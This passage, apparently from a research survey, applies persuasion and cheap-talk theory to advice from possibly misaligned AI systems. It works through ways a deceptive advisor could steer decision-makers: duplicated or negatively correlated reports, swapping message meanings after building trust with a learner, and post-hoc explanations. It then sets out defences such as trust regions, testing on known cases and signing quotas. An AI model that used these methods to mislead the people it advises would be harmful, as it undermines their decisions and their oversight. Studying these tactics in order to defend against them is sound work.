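These results depend on her knowing the bias. Suppose she thinks it is 0.1 when it is really 0.5. The system then reports "high" whatever the facts, because even when the project deserves nothing, the system's ideal spending of 0.5 is closer to 0.65 than to 0.15. She spends 0.65 every time and loses 0.106 on average, more than the 0.083 she would have lost alone, and the steering share rises from zero to 38 per cent. Uncertainty about the bias also weakens the case for delegation. If the system has a 90 per cent chance of no bias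 and a 10 per cent chance of a bias of 1, letting it act directly gives her an average loss of 0.1, so she would do better deciding alone.

The negative margin also depends on the manager choosing an amount, whereas many requests from an AI system to a human need only a yes or a no. If the decider refuses by default, the system asks for approval whenever approval would serve its goals, and she agrees if those requests are good for her on average. If she agrees, the result is the same as with direct action; otherwise, it is the same as with no advice. The advisory role therefore can't leave her worse off than direct action, though it may leave her no better off. In the earlier example with three equal groups of contracts, the advisor had no reason to recommend the contracts that harmed both sides, so it didn't need to commit to a disclosure rule, and its steering share is 100 per cent with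 cheap talk too.

### Advisors that want the same thing whatever the facts

The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, ask when an advisor of this kind can persuade anyone without committing to a disclosure rule. Their main example is a think tank advising a lawmaker who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or keep the status quo. One reform is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker passes a reform only if she is at least 75 per cent sure that it is the good one. The think tank gets a payoff of 2 if she passes reform 2, 1 if she passes reform 1 and 0 if she keeps the status quo, whichever reform is good.

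Without advice, the lawmaker keeps the status quo. If she believed every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend reform 2. In one equilibrium, however, its recommendations give her some information. Out of 120 such decisions, with each reform good in 60, the think tank recommends reform 2 whenever it is good and in 20 cases where it is bad. It recommends reform 1 in the other 40. A recommendation of reform 2 is then right in 60 cases out of 80, which leaves the lawmaker indifferent between passing it and keeping the status quo, and she passes it half the time. She always passes reform 1 when the think tank recommends it. Either recommendation gives the think tank an average score of 1, so it has no reason to prefer one.

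The think tank would score 2 by deciding itself, so its steering share is 50 per cent. With commitment, it could make the same recommendations, she would follow all of them, and it would score 5/3, a share of 83 per cent. Suppose a good reform is worth 1 to her and a bad one is worth −3, which gives the 75 per cent threshold. She then gains 1/3 on average with or without commitment, so commitment again helps only the think tank. With no advice she would get 0, and if the think tank decided she would lose 1 on average.

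*Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* also shows that an advisor can achieve a given payoff above its no-advice payoff if and only if some disclosure rule would give it at least that much after every message. For the think tank, revealing the whole truth guarantees at least 1. No rule guarantees the prosecutor more than the no-advice payoff, because the judge's beliefs after each message must average to 30 per cent, so at least one message must leave her at 30 per cent or below, where she acquits. On the graph of the advisor's payoff, commitment allowed a straight line between any two points, but cheap talk allows only horizontal lines, because an advisor would never send a message that gave it a lower payoff than another. Lipnowski and Ravid call the resulting curve the quasiconcave envelope.

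The think tank therefore needs at least two proposals to influence the lawmaker. With only one, neither side can do better than it would without advice. *Clearly Biased Experts* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2008) finds that an expert whose bias is obvious can still be credible when the question has several dimensions. A seller that offers nine products and earns the same from each has no reason to misreport which is best. Suppose each product's value to a buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and so is the value of her best alternative elsewhere. Without advice, she expects 0.5 from any product and buys half the time. Once the seller names the best one, she expects 0.9 from it and buys 90 per cent of the time. The steering share is 80 per cent, and her expected payoff rises from 0.625 to 0.905. The seller can't credibly say how good the best product is, because it would always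 call that product excellent.

Lipnowski and Ravid prove that, with finitely many states and actions, an advisor of this kind either gets its ideal outcome from cheap talk or would gain from commitment at almost every prior. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) shows that, under its assumptions, whenever such an advisor's cheap talk changes the decision, some other outcome would be better for one side and no worse for the other. If the lawmaker always passed reform 2 when the think tank recommended it, the think tank would gain and she would lose nothing. But she must sometimes decline to pass it, because otherwise the think tank would recommend it every time.

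### A record of past advice

An advisor that people consult repeatedly may tell the truth now so that they will believe it later. Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, analyse a seller who faces a new customer each time and whose goods are high quality a third of the time. A customer gains 1 from buying a good item and loses 1 from buying a bad one, and the seller gains 1 from every sale. This is the prosecutor's problem with a prior of one third. If the seller could commit to a disclosure rule, he would sell two-thirds of his stock and customers would gain nothing on average. If he could not commit and met only one customer, he would sell nothing.

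The seller can build credibility if all his claims are publicly recorded and accurately reviewed. After a false claim, customers stop believing him for long enough to cancel what he gained from it. If he cares enough about later sales, he can then be honest, and he and the customers each gain 1/3 per item on average. Lying sometimes would give him the same average profit. When reviews are less reliable, customers sometimes stop believing him after honest claims, and his average profit falls to (2p − 1) ÷ (3p), where p is the probability that a review is right. That is 0.30 at 90 per cent accuracy and 0.11 at 60 per cent.

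| What customers can see | Seller's average profit | Customers' average gain | Steering share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the past | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Every past claim, with accurate reviews | 0.33 | up to 0.33 | 33% |
| A summary rating that suits the seller | almost 0.67 | almost 0 | almost 67% |

The bottom row comes from what Best and Quigley call a review aggregator, which publishes only a rating of "good" or "bad". It tests the seller's record after long periods, at times customers cannot predict. The seller can then mislead a fixed share of customers and still pass nearly every test. According to the abstract of the later journal version, *Persuasion for the long run*, such coarse summaries can support, without loss, any pattern of communication that the advisor prefers to one-off cheap talk. These patterns include an honest one, so a rating doesn't have to hurt customers. But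 a summary can remove the limit that a detailed record puts on the seller's gains from lying.

Best and Quigley also describe a real case from 2002, when the National Association of Securities Dealers, an American industry body, required brokerages to publish the overall distribution of their recommendations. The share of "buy" recommendations fell from 60 to 42 per cent, and prices began to respond more strongly to them. The model predicts both changes, though the figures don't show whether clients made better investments.

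Reputation can make even a very biased advisor useful. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025), the decider's best payoff from repeated advice falls as the advisor's bias grows, but it always stays above what she would get by ignoring the advice. This result requires both players to observe essentially all of each other's strategy after every round, which is far more than a user knows about a chatbot.

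Reputation restrains an advisor only if the advisor also values its future influence more than what it would gain by lying now. If Best and Quigley's seller values each later sale 1 per cent less than the one before, all his future honest selling is worth about 33 ordinary sales. He gains by telling any single lie that earns him more than that, whatever the customers do afterwards.

### Copies that anyone can test

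Unlike a human expert, an AI model can advise on the same question a thousand times from the same starting point. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, treats repeated runs of a model on one scenario as a probability distribution over its recommendations. He compared versions of Meta's Llama from before and after alignment training (the stage that fits a model to its developer's values) and found that the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when the context justified a change. He presents this rigidity as a problem for organisations that need flexible advice, but it also makes the model's behaviour easier to predict.

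A fixed model with predictable responses comes close to having a disclosure rule. The decider can learn the rule by testing the model on cases where she knows the right answer. Suppose she runs the prosecutor's model on 700 defendants known to be innocent. If it follows his best rule, it will report about 300 of them as guilty, with a standard deviation of about 13. A model that reported half of them would give about 350, so she could tell the two apart. The test benefits the decider because she learns when to ignore the model, and it benefits the advisor because she will believe the model in the remaining cases. It works only if the model treats real cases the same way it treats test cases.

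Measuring how often a model gives each recommendation, without checking whether the recommendations are right, is a weaker safeguard. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) studies a sender who can change its disclosure rule unnoticed as long as the overall frequency of each message stays the same. Under this constraint, the prosecutor has no incentive to abandon his 60 per cent rule. He must report exactly sixty defendants in a hundred as guilty, and he gets sixty convictions whichever sixty he picks, so he gains nothing by including or excluding guilty ones. But an advisor with even a slight preference for convicting the innocent would fill all sixty places with innocent defendants, without changing the frequencies.

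Running a model many times also allows selective reporting. Suppose the prosecutor's test flags three-sevenths of innocent defendants and all guilty ones, and he can secretly run it twice and show the judge a positive result if he gets one. He would then get a positive result for about 67 per cent of innocent defendants, and seeing one would raise the judge's estimate of the probability of guilt to only 39 per cent. If she suspects this, she acquits. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows that an advisor who can run extra experiments may still achieve its full commitment payoff if the decider has a suitable way to punish it. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) finds that in many natural settings the advisor cannot achieve that payoff if the decider is uncertain enough about what type of advisor she faces. Keeping a log of every run would protect the decider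 from selective reporting, but it would also help the advisor by making an honest-looking disclosure rule credible again.

### A chance that the advisor is honest

An advisor may also gain credibility because the decider isn't sure it is misaligned. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) consider a head of state who wants a firm to invest in her country. She announces how the central bank will report on the economy. With probability x the bank follows that procedure, and otherwise she secretly chooses what it reports. For an AI advisor, x could be the probability that it follows its published specification.

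The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. A large investment (2) earns the firm 1 in a good economy and loses 1 in a bad one, while a small investment (1) earns 3/4 or loses 1/4. Without advice, the firm makes the small investment.

| Arrangement | Average investment | Firm's average profit | Steering share |
|---|---|---|---|
| x is 3/4 or more | 1.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| x is exactly 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 33% |
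| x is below 2/3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0% |
| The head of state decides | 2 | 0 | 100% |

When the bank is fully reliable, its report is just informative enough to attract investment, and the firm earns no more than it would without advice. When the bank's reliability x falls to 2/3, a vague report would no longer persuade the firm, so the head of state must commission a completely accurate one. The firm therefore gains from trusting the bank less, which Lipnowski and colleagues call productive mistrust. If x falls any further, even an accurate official report fails to persuade the firm, and the head of state abruptly loses all influence. They also cite Min's result that, in Crawford and Sobel's example, some chance of commitment helps both sides compared with none. More credibility can therefore help or hurt the decider, depending on how credible the advisor already is and how far the two sides'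 aims differ.

A simpler version of the judge's problem shows what happens when the advisor really is misaligned. Suppose the prosecutor is honest with probability h and otherwise calls everyone guilty, and the judge can't tell which kind she has. His word convinces her if

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − h)) ≥ 0.5

which holds when h is at least 4/7, about 57 per cent. If h is 90 per cent, she is right 93 per cent of the time on average, well above the 70 per cent she would manage alone. But in the one case in ten where the prosecutor is misaligned, she convicts all hundred defendants and is right only 30 per cent of the time. His steering share in that case is 100 per cent and the safety margin is zero. Listening is still the right choice for a judge who cares about her average accuracy; Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, work out what a decider should do if she wants to guard against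 the worst case.

The same prosecutor would have achieved nothing if the judge had thought him only 50 per cent likely to be honest. He succeeds here because the judge is more confident in his honesty, not because he is better informed or more eloquent. A misaligned advisor can succeed against a decider who reasons correctly only if she is uncertain about its aims, as this judge is, or has some reason to believe it despite knowing them, such as a shared interest, a reputation it needs to protect or a rule she has measured.

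## Theory: steering people who make systematic errors in weighing evidence

A decider who knows the advisor's disclosure rule and applies Bayes' rule correctly will not do worse on average by listening. Someone who makes a systematic error in weighing evidence can, because the advisor can design its messages to exploit the error.

The purchasing manager's ten memos, for example, all rest on the same facts. She thinks an offer has a 40 per cent chance of being good, and any one of the memos, read alone, would rightly raise her estimate to 45 per cent. If she counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence, her estimate rises to 84 per cent and she signs.

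Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. The decider knows how reliable each source is but treats the sources as independent when they are not. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, work out how far an advisor can exploit it. Their advisor commits to a disclosure rule, as the prosecutor does, but it sends several messages at once and controls how they depend on one another. Let p(ω) be the prior probability of a state ω, and μᵢ(ω) the correct posterior after message i alone. After m messages, the decider's mistaken posterior is proportional to

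μ₁(ω) × μ₂(ω) × … × μₘ(ω) ÷ p(ω)^(m−1)

Each μᵢ already includes the prior, so the division leaves it in the result once instead of m times. For the ten memos, the expression comes to 1.30 for "good" and 0.25 for "bad", so the probability of "good" is 1.30 ÷ 1.55, or 84 per cent.

### Repeating the same report to the judge

The prosecutor's best single report named all thirty guilty defendants and thirty of the seventy innocent ones. He can do better if the judge neglects correlation, meaning that she treats related reports as independent evidence. He can then send her several copies of the same report under different letterheads.

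The judge starts with odds of 3 to 7 that a defendant is guilty and convicts once they reach 1 to 1, so the evidence has to multiply her odds by 7/3. If a report names every guilty defendant and a fraction x of the innocent ones, it multiplies the odds by 1/x. She applies that factor once for each copy, so m copies are enough when

(1/x)^m = 7/3, or x = (3/7)^(1/m)

With two copies, x is about 65 per cent. The prosecutor can then name forty-six innocent defendants along with the thirty guilty ones. Anyone he names has a 40 per cent chance of being guilty, but the judge believes the chance is 50 per cent.

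| Copies of the report | Convictions (also the steering share) | Convicted who are guilty | Judge's verdicts that are right | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 70% | 40 points |
| 2 | 76% | 40% | 54% | 24 points |
| 3 | 83% | 36% | 47% | 17 points |
| 10 | 94% | 32% | 36% | 6 points |
| No limit | close to 100% | close to 30% | close to 30% | close to 0 |

With two or more copies, the judge does worse than the 70 per cent she would get by ignoring the prosecutor. He knows no more than he did before, and a judge who read only one copy would draw the right conclusion from it.

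### An advisor that wants the decider to be wrong

Plain repetition is enough for a sender like the prosecutor, who wants a conviction whatever the facts. Levy and colleagues also consider an "evil" sender, who wants the decider to believe the opposite of the truth.

An investor thinks a share is equally likely to rise or fall. She gains 1 from buying before a rise or selling before a fall, loses 2 from trading the wrong way, and gets 0 if she does nothing. She should therefore trade only if she is at least two-thirds sure of the direction. The advisor knows the direction and scores 1 whenever she trades the wrong way.

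A single report has to be right two-thirds of the time, because the decider wouldn't trade on a less reliable one. The advisor can therefore mislead her in only a third of cases, and she breaks even.

Two identical reports can each be less reliable and still persuade her to trade. If each is right 58.6 per cent of the time, one report gives odds of 1.41 to 1. She multiplies 1.41 by itself, gets 2 to 1, and trades. Both reports are wrong 41.4 per cent of the time, so the advisor now succeeds that often. Each report can be weaker when there are more copies, which Levy and colleagues call amplification. But identical reports can never mislead her more than half the time. She knows how reliable a report is, so one that makes her expect a rise must in fact come more often before rises than before falls.

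To get past half, the advisor makes its reports disagree with one another, which Levy and colleagues call negative correlation. Suppose it sends ten reports and the investor knows that each is right 60 per cent of the time. In a third of cases, the advisor makes all ten right. In the other two-thirds, it makes four right and six wrong. Each report is then right with probability

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.6

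which is what she expects. When she sees six reports against four, she cancels four from each side and is left with two for the wrong direction. Her odds are 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, which makes her 69 per cent sure, and she trades. The advisor has packed the correct reports into the cases where it gives up on misleading her, much as a party drawing electoral districts packs its opponents' voters into a few seats. The same trick with three reports misleads her half the time.

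| Reports | Wrong trades (also the steering share) | Investor's average result | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 41% | −0.24 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 50% | −0.50 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 67% | −1 | 1 |
| 100 | 89% | −1.67 | 0.33 |
| No limit | close to 100% | close to −2 | close to 0 |

The row for a hundred reports uses the same construction. Each report is right about 53 per cent of the time, and when the advisor misleads her, fifty-three of the hundred are wrong and forty-seven are right.

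Levy and colleagues prove that this works for any finite number of states and any belief the advisor wants the decider to hold in each one. As the number of reports grows, the advisor's expected payoff approaches what it would get if it could choose her beliefs freely. That payoff is as good as the one from acting directly, unless the advisor wants something she would refuse whatever she believed, such as giving the firm away for nothing.

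When all ten reports agree, they are right, and when they split six to four, the four are right. If the investor understood this pattern, she would trade correctly every time on the same messages that now mislead her in two cases out of three.

### How much neglect the result needs

Levy and colleagues describe their analysis as a worst case. Their advisor can commit to a joint rule for all its messages and send as many as it likes, and their decider notices no correlation among them.

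There is good evidence that people make this mistake to some degree. Levy and colleagues cite an experiment by Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann, *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), and two others on financial and allocation decisions. Senkov and Kerman (2025), in *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews*, add psychological studies in which people struggled to work with joint probabilities. They also cite Pietro Ortoleva and Erik Snowberg, who argue that correlation neglect can make voters overconfident and that overconfidence predicts extreme political views. It is harder to establish how large the bias is, which matters when the advisor can send only a few messages.

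Discounting copies of a report protects the decider less when the advisor can send many. Suppose the judge counts every copy after the first at half weight. Ten copies then count as much as five and a half independent reports, and the prosecutor wins 90 per cent of his cases. If she counts the extra copies at only a tenth of their weight, he still wins 75 per cent, and she is right 55 per cent of the time. He can approach 100 per cent by adding copies as long as she gives each one a fixed weight above zero. To stop him, she has to cap the total weight she gives to everything that might come from one source.

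The simplest cap is one report. If the investor picks one of her ten reports at random and ignores the other nine, she is 60 per cent sure of the direction, does nothing, and loses nothing. The firm could likewise allow its AI system one memo per offer. A cap of one gives up whatever the investor could have learned from several independent reports, so it makes most sense when she can't tell who is behind the reports.

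### Which errors help the advisor

Correlation neglect is one of many ways to misjudge evidence. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) shows that the concave-envelope method, which gave the prosecutor's best rule against a correct reasoner, also works for a large class of mistaken updating rules. The paper uses the method to examine when persuasion benefits the advisor and when it harms the decider.

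Applying the method to the judge requires only t, the true probability of guilt at which she convicts. The prosecutor can win 0.3 ÷ t of his cases, just as he could against a judge who deliberately set her threshold at t. An error changes t without her noticing. The table below assumes that the prosecutor sends a single report. A judge who counts evidence double squares the factor by which it should change her odds, and one who counts it at half strength takes the square root of that factor. A judge who ignores the prior starts from even odds whenever a report arrives.

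| Judge's error | True probability of guilt at which she convicts | Convictions | Verdicts that are right | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% | 70% | 40 points |
| Counts evidence double | 40% | 76% | 54% | 24 points |
| Counts evidence at half strength | 70% | 43% | 87% | 57 points |
| Ignores the prior | 30% | 100% | 30% | 0 |

The judge does worst if she ignores how rare guilt is. The prosecutor can then win every case by sending her the same uninformative report about every defendant.

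The judge who underrates evidence does best, because the prosecutor needs better evidence to persuade her. She is right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a judge who weighs evidence correctly. With an honest expert, though, she would make mistakes that the other judge would not, such as wrongly acquitting when his evidence made guilt 60 per cent likely.

Small errors that don't build up have small effects. Suppose the judge's probability is always within five points of the correct one. At worst she convicts when guilt is 45 per cent likely, so the prosecutor wins 67 per cent of cases and she is right in 63 per cent. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (Chen and Lin, 2023) proves more generally that if every action is the single best one in some state, a decider who always picks a nearly optimal action changes the advisor's best payoff only slightly, whether her mistakes help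 or hurt the advisor. Correlation neglect is dangerous because the decider's error grows with every message the advisor adds.

A wrong prior lies between these cases. It can take the decider below her no-advice payoff, but according to Levy and colleagues, Alonso and Câmara (2016) found that full manipulation is impossible in an example much like the evil sender's, where the decider's only error is her prior. If the investor wrongly thinks a rise is 80 per cent likely, then without advice she buys every time and is wrong before every fall, which is half the time. To make her sell before a rise, the advisor needs a message that points to a fall. Because she weighs that message correctly, it would have to come more often before falls than before rises, and before a fall it would lead her to the right trade. So however wrong her prior is, the advisor can't mislead her in more than half of all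 cases.

Some errors even protect the decider. Senkov and Kerman describe a company that must decide whether to continue or cancel a project and cares only whether it is profitable. The company asks a consultant, who cares only whether the project is sustainable. Each scores 1 when the decision suits its concern. Profitable projects are more likely to be sustainable, but a naive company assumes the two qualities are unrelated.

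| Arrangement | Company's expected score | Consultant's expected score | Steering share | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0% | |
| Advice to a company that knows the connection | 0.70 | 0.95 | 86% | 0.05 |
| Advice to a naive company | 0.758 | 0.892 | 69% | 0.108 |
| The consultant decides | 0.65 | 1 | 100% | 0 |

The naive company underestimates how often a sustainable project is also profitable. A recommendation to continue is therefore less persuasive to it, so the consultant has to approve more of the profitable but unsustainable projects to convince it. In this model, the error helps the company if and only if it makes the company underestimate the probability of states in which both sides want the same thing. With a different prior, the same error could make the company worse off.

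The advisor can also exploit a decider's errors through timing. A decider who reasons correctly ends with the same posterior whether she gets the facts all at once or in stages, so the advisor gains nothing by spreading them out. Azrieli and Das (2025) show in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that the advisor often gains by disclosing them in stages when the decider updates incorrectly. If the advisor is also biased, the most it can expect from staged disclosure is what it would get if neither side were biased.

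### Deciders who learn from results

So far the decider has known at least how reliable each message is, but the user of an AI system usually has to learn this from experience. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, study an advisor and a decider who meet over many rounds. In each round, the decider first uses past results to choose how she will respond to each possible message. The advisor, which has made no commitment, then chooses what its messages will mean in that round.

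Many learning methods guarantee what computer scientists call no regret, which means that over a long run the decider does almost as well as she would have with the best fixed response to each message. One fixed response is to ignore the messages and always do what she would have done alone, so a no-regret learner keeps her no-advice payoff on average, even if she doesn't know the advisor's aims or its rule for what to disclose.

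This kind of learning also restores the power the advisor lost when it could not commit. A judge who looks only at the prosecutor's results, and not at his motives, can learn to trust him. If he follows a rule very close to his 60 per cent rule for long enough, without announcing it, she finds that convicting when he recommends it gives her slightly better results than acquitting, so she convicts. Lin and Chen prove that an advisor using a fixed rule can get close to its full commitment payoff against any no-regret learner, and that the shortfall shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

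The advisor can do much better than that against some no-regret learners by changing its rule. A mean-based learner adds up what each action would have earned in all past rounds with the same message, and almost always takes the action with the highest total. Several standard algorithms work this way, and a user who judges an advisor by its overall record does roughly the same.

Lin and Chen's example of this can be put in terms of the firm. Half of the offers are good, and the manager has three choices:

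- Sign the offer, which earns 1 if it is good and loses 1 if it is bad.
- Leave it on the table, which earns nothing.
- Block it so that nobody can sign, which loses 1 if it is good and earns a tiny amount if it is bad.

The advisor secretly serves a rival that takes every offer the manager leaves. The rival gains 2 from a good offer, loses 2 from a bad one, and gets nothing if she signs or blocks the offer. A manager who reasons correctly leaves an offer only if it is at least as likely to be bad as good, so the rival can't profit from her on average. Its benchmark, the best it could do with commitment, is therefore 0.

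Over a thousand offers, the advisor spends the first five hundred building a record. It labels bad offers red and good ones green, and she learns to block the red ones and sign the green ones. Then it swaps the labels:

- **Red offers are now good.** Blocking had earned her almost nothing, so a few losses make its total negative. The total for signing red offers is negative too, because it would have lost about 250 in the first half, and the new offers make that up only at the very end. Leaving them, with a total of zero, looks best. The rival picks up nearly 250 good offers and gains 2 from each.
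- **Green offers are now bad.** Signing them has a credit of about 250 from the first half. She loses 1 each time, but the total stays positive almost to the end, so she keeps signing.

The rival makes about 500 from a thousand offers, or 1/2 per offer, against a benchmark of 0. It could have made 1 per offer if the advisor had controlled the decisions itself, so the steering share is about 50 per cent. The manager earns about 250 in the first half and loses it in the second, so she ends with zero, the same as with no advice. Honest labels would have earned her 500.

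A stronger kind of learning prevents this. A decider has no swap regret if she also couldn't have done noticeably better by changing one of her habits, for example by signing every red offer she had left. The manager fails this test, because nearly every red offer she left was good. To pass it, she would have to group her past cases by what she did as well as by what the advisor told her, and check the results in each group. Lin and Chen prove that an advisor facing a no-swap-regret learner can't get much more than its benchmark, even if it knows exactly how she learns and changes its rule every round.

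These guarantees have limits that matter for AI advice. The cap can fail if the decider has private information, as bidders in an auction do. All the results concern averages over many rounds, so they don't protect her from being misled once about a very large contract. She can learn only if she finds out in time how her decisions turned out.

### Explaining facts the decider already has

An advisor can also change a decider's mind without giving her new facts. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) study persuaders who change what people conclude from past data by proposing a way of organising it.

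Suppose the manager has records of ten past deliveries from a supplier, of which six were on time, including the last two. If the supplier has always had a 60 per cent chance of being on time, the probability of that exact sequence is about 0.0012. The AI system suggests that the supplier fixed its problems after the eighth delivery and went from 50 per cent to 100 per cent, which makes the sequence's probability 0.0039, about three times as high. If she adopts whichever explanation fits the record better, she will be certain that the next delivery will be on time. But a supplier with a constant 60 per cent chance would be on time twice in a row 36 per cent of the time, and the system chose the turning point after seeing the record. If the last two deliveries had been late, it could have looked for a different explanation.

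A decider can demand more of an explanation than a good fit to one record. Ispano (2023), in *The perils of a coherent narrative*, considers a decider who hears an account of what upcoming news will mean and adopts it only if it gets the frequency of each piece of news right. This test rules out some false accounts, but not all of them.

Suppose a machine flags 60 per cent of defendants at random. The judge knows how often it flags people but doesn't know that it does so at random. The prosecutor tells her that it flags every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. That matches the frequency she has seen:

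0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

She concludes that a flagged defendant is 50 per cent likely to be guilty and convicts 60 of every 100 defendants, but only 18 of those 60 are guilty. The prosecutor's steering share is 60 per cent, the same as with his best honest report. She is right 46 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent if she decided alone.

The prosecutor can win every case if he waits for each result before explaining it. He gives the account above when the machine flags someone. When it doesn't, he tells the judge that guilty people know how to avoid the machine, so it fails to flag all of them but only one-seventh of the innocent. This account also matches the share of defendants who go unflagged, since 0.3 + 0.7 × 1/7 is 0.4, and it makes an unflagged defendant 75 per cent likely to be guilty. The two accounts contradict each other, but the judge hears only one of them in any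 given case. Ispano finds that both sides can benefit when the persuader is free to choose his account after seeing the result, although this judge is right only 30 per cent of the time, the same as if the prosecutor gave the verdicts himself.

She could stop him from switching accounts by making him write down, before the machine runs, what each result would mean. That would bring her back to 46 per cent. To discover that the flags mean nothing, she would have to run the machine on defendants whose guilt or innocence she already knows.

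## Theory: decision rules for using an advisor who may be misaligned

A decider can choose how she will respond to advice before she knows whether the advisor is on her side. Dworczak and Smolin work out which response gives her the highest guaranteed payoff. In their model, the advisor is aligned with a known probability, called the alignment probability, and an aligned advisor truthfully reports what it knows. A misaligned advisor can send any message, and the decider assumes it will send the one that hurts her most.

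### Yes-or-no decisions

A judge who follows the prosecutor's advice is right every time if he knows the truth and reports it, and wrong every time if he is the worst possible prosecutor, who accuses the seventy innocent defendants and clears the thirty guilty ones. Her guaranteed accuracy from following advice therefore equals the alignment probability. She would be right 70 per cent of the time if she acquitted everyone, so she should follow the advice only if the alignment probability exceeds 0.7.

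For any choice between acting and not acting, let G be the average gain per case from acting wherever it helps, and L the average loss per case from acting wherever it harms. The threshold is

max(L, G) ÷ (L + G)

The judge gains 0.3 per case from convicting the guilty and loses 0.7 from convicting the innocent, so the threshold is again 0.7. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad, L is 7 and the threshold rises to 7 ÷ 7.3, or about 0.96. The threshold is never below one half. Above the threshold she should follow every recommendation, and below it she should follow none.

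This threshold is stricter than the 57 per cent that was enough when the dishonest prosecutor called everyone guilty. A judge who is 65 per cent sure her prosecutor is honest would gain by listening if that were the only kind of dishonesty she faced. She gives up this gain to protect herself against a worse kind.

The guarantee is an average over both kinds of prosecutor. If she follows him and he is the worst kind, she gets every verdict wrong. She also has no safety margin, as with the prosecutor who called everyone guilty.

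The formula doesn't include how well the advisor argues. The worst-case advisor can already send any message, so eloquence can't lower her guarantee while she follows the rule. The rule also doesn't require her to act against her own judgment. Dworczak and Smolin show that, with finitely many messages, there is an adversarial strategy against which the rule is the ordinary Bayesian response to every message she might hear.

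Persuasion can still hurt her by moving her off the rule, and experiments are needed to find out how often that happens to real people. It can also inflate her estimate of the alignment probability. Suppose the true figure is 60 per cent and a few weeks of helpful answers convince her that it is 80. She starts to follow the advice, and her guaranteed accuracy drops from 70 to 60 per cent. The model assumes she knows the alignment probability, so the guarantee depends on her getting that number from a source the advisor can't influence.

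### Decisions that allow a partial response

A decider who can respond by degrees has a better option than following all of the advice or none of it. Suppose the purchasing manager must decide how much of next year's stock to order from a new supplier, from none (0) to all (1). The supplier is equally likely to be good or bad. The right order is 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad, and her loss is the square of the difference between her order and the right one. Without advice she orders half and loses 0.25. The AI system has its own estimate of the probability that the supplier is good, and that estimate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

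Dworczak and Smolin show that her best rule has a trust region, a set of reported beliefs that she takes at face value. She treats any report outside it as if it lay on the boundary. At an alignment probability of 90 per cent, the region here runs from 24 to 76 per cent, so a report of 99 per cent leads her to order 76 per cent of the stock. The upper boundary is 76 per cent because a higher report could come from an honest system that is confident the supplier is good or a hostile one that thinks the supplier is bad. Given both possibilities, she should believe there is exactly a 76 per cent chance that the supplier is good.

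| Alignment probability | Reports taken at face value | Guaranteed average loss | Steering share if the advisor is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | none | 0.250 | 0% |
| 60% | 45% to 55% | 0.247 | 6% |
| 75% | 36% to 64% | 0.233 | 18% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% | 0.203 | 40% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% | 0.172 | 77% |

She would lose 0.75 on average if a hostile system placed the orders itself. At an alignment probability of 90 per cent, the trust region limits her loss to 0.45 even with the worst possible advisor, a safety margin of 0.30. With an honest advisor, it raises her loss only slightly, to 0.176 from the 0.167 she would lose by believing every report. But the last column rises with her confidence, so the more confident she is in an advisor, the further it could steer her if she were wrong about it.

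Dworczak and Smolin apply the idea to a program that estimates the chance that a scan shows a tumour. The doctor would take intermediate estimates at face value, and treat near-certain ones as strong evidence but confirm them with another test. The range of estimates she takes at face value need not be symmetrical, because it shifts towards beliefs at which new information changes her action least. If missing a tumour is much worse than a false alarm, the doctor already leans towards treatment, so she can safely believe high estimates more readily than low ones.

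With only two possible states of the world, advice is worthless in the worst case unless the advisor is more likely than not to be aligned, because a hostile advisor can lie often enough to cancel out the honest reports. More states make this harder. Suppose a manager must choose one of ten suppliers, only one of which is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. If the system is honest with probability 30 per cent, the supplier it names is good at least 30 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a random pick. A hostile system could make the advice useless only if the probability of alignment were 10 per cent or less.

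In general, with N states, the minimum probability of alignment lies between 1/N and 1/2, depending on what the advisor knows. This assumes that every piece of information is of some use to the decider. If she could also choose no supplier, and a bad supplier cost her nine times what a good one earned her, a 30 per cent chance that the advisor is aligned would be far too low.

### Letting the AI decide within limits

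A decider can also let the AI decide within limits. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) models a designer who knows what share of each group would benefit from a treatment but not which individuals would. She fixes how many people in each group will get the treatment, and the AI picks them. An aligned AI picks people the treatment would help, and a misaligned one picks people the treatment would harm.

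The firm can do the same by authorising its system to sign a fixed number of contracts. Each signature up to the fortieth adds $10,000 to the best case and takes $10,000 off the worst. At forty signatures, the firm earns $400,000 if the system is aligned and loses $400,000 if it is hostile. Fudenberg and Liang prove that the best case always improves by as much as the worst case worsens if the designer can't rule out that the AI's data would identify every success and every failure.

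With a quota of exactly forty signatures, the manager needs an alignment probability above 50 per cent to follow the advisor's recommendations. Without a limit, the probability would have to be above 60 per cent, because a hostile advisor could get all sixty bad offers signed.

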